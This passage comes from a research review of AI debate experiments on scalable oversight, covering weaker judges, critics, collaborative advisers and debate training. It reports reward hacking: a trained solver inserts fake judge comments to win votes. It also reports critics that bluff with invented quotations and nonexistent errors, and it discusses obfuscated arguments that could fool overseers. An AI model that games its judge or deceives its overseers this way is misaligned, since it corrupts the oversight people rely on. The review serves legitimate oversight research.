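The acceptance rates also don't measure how often the models accepted false claims. The dataset labelled some of the rumours "unverified" rather than "false", so some of those may have been true. A language model checked the posts against their source tweets, so a few posts may have claimed more than the tweets supported.

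It is also unclear how much of the error came from the selection. The later paper tests six downloadable models on arranged feeds and on ordinary reports of the same events. If one feed is picked at random from each group, the arranged one produces the stronger belief in the rumour about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This is surprisingly low, because the researchers had chosen arranged feeds that had already worked on another model. These models may often accept such claims whether or not anyone is trying to mislead them.

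When Hu and colleagues removed the post that, read alone, had the strongest effect on a model, the model stopped accepting the rumour in 15.5% of the arranged feeds, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. But in invented worlds where the researchers knew all the facts, models responded to separate posts in much the same way when the posts really did establish the claim. So a post's influence on a reader doesn't show whether the reader has been misled.

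Hu and colleagues instead checked whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. Their program found such a post in 6.3% of the feeds about rumours and 38.8% of similar feeds about claims that weren't rumours. When they gave four models the result, the models' decisions about which claims to accept became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate.

About two-thirds of these claims were rumours, so some of the improvement could have come from models accepting fewer claims of any kind. The program also considers posts one at a time. If one post says the café had two doors and another says police had locked both, the program finds no support for the claim that every door was locked.

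## Tests of debate before weaker judges, 2023 to 2026

To test whether debate helps a judge, researchers need questions that they can answer and the judge can't. They can hide information from the judge, for instance by asking it about a short story that only the debaters have read. Or they can show the judge everything and choose problems too hard for it, such as competition mathematics for a small language model.

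Experiments that hide a text from the judge bear only indirectly on obfuscated arguments. A judge who hasn't read the story lacks information, and one good quotation may settle the question. With an obfuscated argument, the judge can already see every step but lacks the computation to check them, as when a judge can't follow the mathematics.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out two drawbacks of using a less capable judge. The judge may reason about arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise, and the gap between two current models may not resemble the gap between people and superhuman AI. Hiding text from the judge instead leaves its ability to reason intact.

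### Judges who couldn't read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023; described in Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*) tested debate before judges who couldn't read the text being debated. The researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters could show the judges certified quotations. In a second format, consultancy, a single adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Guessing would score 50% in either format. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

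Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then used language models as debaters and got the same result. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as advisers did under consultancy. Michael questions the consultancy finding because the AI judge believed the adviser about 90% of the time. The adviser was wrong half the time, so a judge that trusting can be right at most about 60% of the time.

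Samuel Arnesen led a follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used a better-calibrated judge and a model trained to debate. Debate was the only format in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

In all three studies, a debater could correct a misleading quotation by supplying one that her opponent had left out, much as a second arguer does in the diamond auction. The studies are therefore good evidence that debate helps when someone misleads by choosing which true statements to present. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that part of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments.

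### Judges who could see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than in the hidden-text studies. Michael says the team also tried exam questions with no source text and didn't get positive results.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees, using debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code and a wargame. They measured the gap in Elo points, as used in chess ratings, where a player 400 points ahead should score about ten points out of eleven. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap, but success fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

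Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who sees both the problem and the proposed answer. One copy of a model proposed an answer and argued for it. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The consultancy version had no critic, and the adviser always argued for its own answer rather than one the researchers had assigned.

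The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100, it is 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 41% because it never identifies a wrong answer.

The first three pairs in the table worked on 976 programming problems and the last two on 120 visual logic puzzles. The "checked" columns show how often the judge had tested the answer for itself, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

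| Debater and judge | Solved alone by debater / judge | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | 99% | 98% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | 67% | 53% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | 82% | 31% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 88% | 91% | +14.0 |
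| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 100% | 100% | +15.7 |

The gains of 14 points or more are statistically significant and the other two changes aren't. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points but was still significant.

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was on its own, and the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less after a critic objected, and tended to report the objection as one side's opinion. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

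Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs that benefited, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. The judges in those pairs accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right answers.

If a judge can at best match its critic, debate can't expose a flaw the critic can't find. Elasky and colleagues say the obfuscated arguments problem doesn't directly apply to their format, partly because the theory assumes one argument and one rebuttal. That description doesn't fit the factoring example from 2020, which runs for ten rounds or more. A better reason is that none of their models was trying to win with a false answer. In a comment on the post *When does debate help a weak judge*, a reader objected that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and the researchers agreed that it wasn't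 adversarial.

### Advisers who try to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have advisers collaborate instead of compete. Two advisers who disagree look for the premise or step that divides them, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. This continues for up to five rounds, and a weaker judge reads the exchange.

The test used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions that one adviser had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much smaller models.

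| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate between the advisers | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each adviser | 57.0% |
| The advisers' attempt to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

The debate figure is about what these judges would get by choosing at random between the advisers' two answers. Jiang and colleagues assume in their theory that a judge with no ability of its own chooses this way.

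The 62.1% depends more on the advisers than on the judge. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, one of the judges accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. The agreed answer was wrong in more than a third of cases. Always believing the stronger adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, and a developer could identify the stronger adviser with an ordinary test.

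For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but lost to it by about three points with stronger ones.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, and say that a dishonest adviser would be a similar problem for either method. An honest adviser can still produce an obfuscated argument by accident, as in amplification. If its partner finds no flaw and adopts the answer, a judge that accepts nearly every answer the advisers agree on will accept it.

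### Judging unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on the same debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each judge chose one of the two statements before the debate and again afterwards.

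About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. In some tests, the researchers wrote beliefs like these into the AI judges' instructions, but the AI judges in the table were not given any.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | p-value |
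|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

The p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is the chance of a change at least this large if debate made no difference. By the usual cut-off of .05, debate helped people and GPT-5.2 but harmed Gemma. Claude Sonnet 4's fall could be due to chance.

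The title overstates the contrast between people and models. The larger models already answered most questions correctly before the debate, so it had little to add, and they all remained more accurate than people afterward. Accuracy among people who heard a single adviser fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but they had started ten points above the debate group. The percentages imply fewer than a hundred people in each group, so the final nine-point difference between the groups could easily be luck.

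The AI judges with a planted false belief also gave mixed results. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Carro and colleagues note that they told judges both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it for good reasons, so some judges may have followed only the first instruction.

They also tried panels of judges. When people voted after a debate, with more confident votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. For three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% after discussion. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models, though these judges were also assigned different personalities.

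Nothing was hidden from the judges, but Carro and colleagues say the questions were hard because they required specialist knowledge rather than many steps of reasoning. The human judges' disadvantage was therefore mainly a lack of information. The study doesn't test whether people can use debate to check an argument too long for them to follow.

### Training against a weaker judge

In the 2025 and 2026 studies described so far, nobody trained the debaters to win. The original proposal was to use debate for training, and training gives a system many chances to discover what fools the judge.

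Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts replace people's ratings. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

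In one version, Alice wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. Her reward was the share of votes in her favour. During training, her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. She had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and these eventually appeared in nearly all her solutions.

In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised each solution and earned the share of the votes that Alice lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lack of a decline more important than the two extra points, because developers who don't have the answers can't tell when to stop training.

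This is a real but small gap in computation, and debate helped only because the researchers limited Bob's criticism to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. However, a critic who has found a subtle mistake may need more than 150 words to explain it.

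The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Bob now mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the question. When Alice could reply, her accuracy returned nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

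In another test, they rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured. He improved only slowly, even though a separate test showed that he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A critic may therefore know that an argument is wrong and still fail to convince the judge, which is a different problem from being unable to find the flaw.

In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier problems. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating several arguments and keeping the most successful. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting for a more successful critic improved it little further.

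### A trained prover and estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train two models to play prover-estimator debate, in which the estimator gives probabilities for sub-claims and the prover tries to show that those probabilities are wrong. The debates were about questions on long stories, and both models could see the text. In the main runs, both models were copies of Llama-3.2-1B, which is very small.

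Each debate started from the prover's claim that a particular answer was correct and went only a few levels deep. Larger models, rather than people, checked the claims by majority vote.

The rewards were as follows:

- The estimator lost the square of the difference between its probability and the truth. Giving a true claim 70% cost it 0.09, and always saying 50% would cost 0.25 per claim.
- The prover gained by choosing sub-claims on which the estimator was badly wrong, and by splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers.

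Guan and Hou trained for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, though the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

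In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

According to the summary of *When Debate Fails*, the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. The results fit only uninformative play, because the prover changed too little from its starting point to have learned to exploit anything.

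Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the theory, but they call the failure structural, not merely a matter of scale. They argue that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium without giving the players a usable signal for getting there. That may be right, and the theorem proves only that a good estimator exists, not that training will find it. But their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from simpler ones. The limitations they list include small models, shallow debates, unreliable checking and no direct training in how to split a claim, and any of these might be enough to prevent learning.

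The rewards also differed from those in the protocol Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, where the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator on the checkers' labels for individual sub-claims. This should have made the estimator's task easier, but its performance still didn't improve reliably. So the failure was in the training, before the protocol's protection against obfuscated arguments could take effect.

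### Testing for hidden flaws

None of these experiments required debaters to build an obfuscated argument. Guan and Hou say they did not create a benchmark of hidden flaws or measure obfuscation.

Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing misleading arguments that cannot be checked when they told players to mislead the judge. They told Alice to give a wrong final answer. At first she did this clumsily, with unexplained leaps and careless omissions, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training she came to ignore the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. When they also told Bob to mislead and the judge was weak, he reported arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the judge often believed him.

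A competent opponent could expose these lies. Alice could also solve most of the problems, so she had little reason to look for a false argument that nobody could refute. A debater has more reason to look for one when the truth is too hard to find or explain.

Format also matters, because in nearly all of these experiments the judge read one continuous transcript, whereas the problem found in 2020 arose when a debate followed a single branch of a much larger argument. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* also used a single transcript, and acknowledged that this could make some questions extremely resource-intensive to resolve and others impossible.

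A direct test could start with factoring. The experimenters multiply two primes and have one debater argue, range by range, that the product has no factors. They know where the false step is because they chose the primes. They can gradually lengthen the primes until the honest debater can no longer factor the product, and see whether she starts to lose at that point.

But judges could learn to distrust arguments about factoring in particular, so the test would also need ordinary subjects, such as physics problems whose answers are known from experiments. For these subjects, the researchers would have to train a debater to win with false answers and see what kinds of argument it finds. The two debaters should be copies of one model with the same information. Otherwise, the dishonest one might win by concealing something the other doesn't know, like the seller of the booby-trapped loan pools.

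The researchers would then have to distinguish a flaw that nobody can find from one the opponent merely missed. They could give the opponent more time and more attempts. If one step in a 64-step argument is false, an opponent who guesses will find it in about one debate in 64. If the opponent remains sure that the conclusion is false but does no better than guessing, even with a hundred times the computation, the argument is probably obfuscated.

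The test also needs true arguments of the same length and style, because a judge could pass a test of only false arguments by rejecting everything. Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate was about true arguments that a judge can't safely accept, so the results should give separate acceptance rates for stable and fragile true arguments.

Guan and Hou's plan for future work ends with a stress test for obfuscation. They first want reliable checking, a prover that splits claims coherently and an estimator whose probabilities improve with training.
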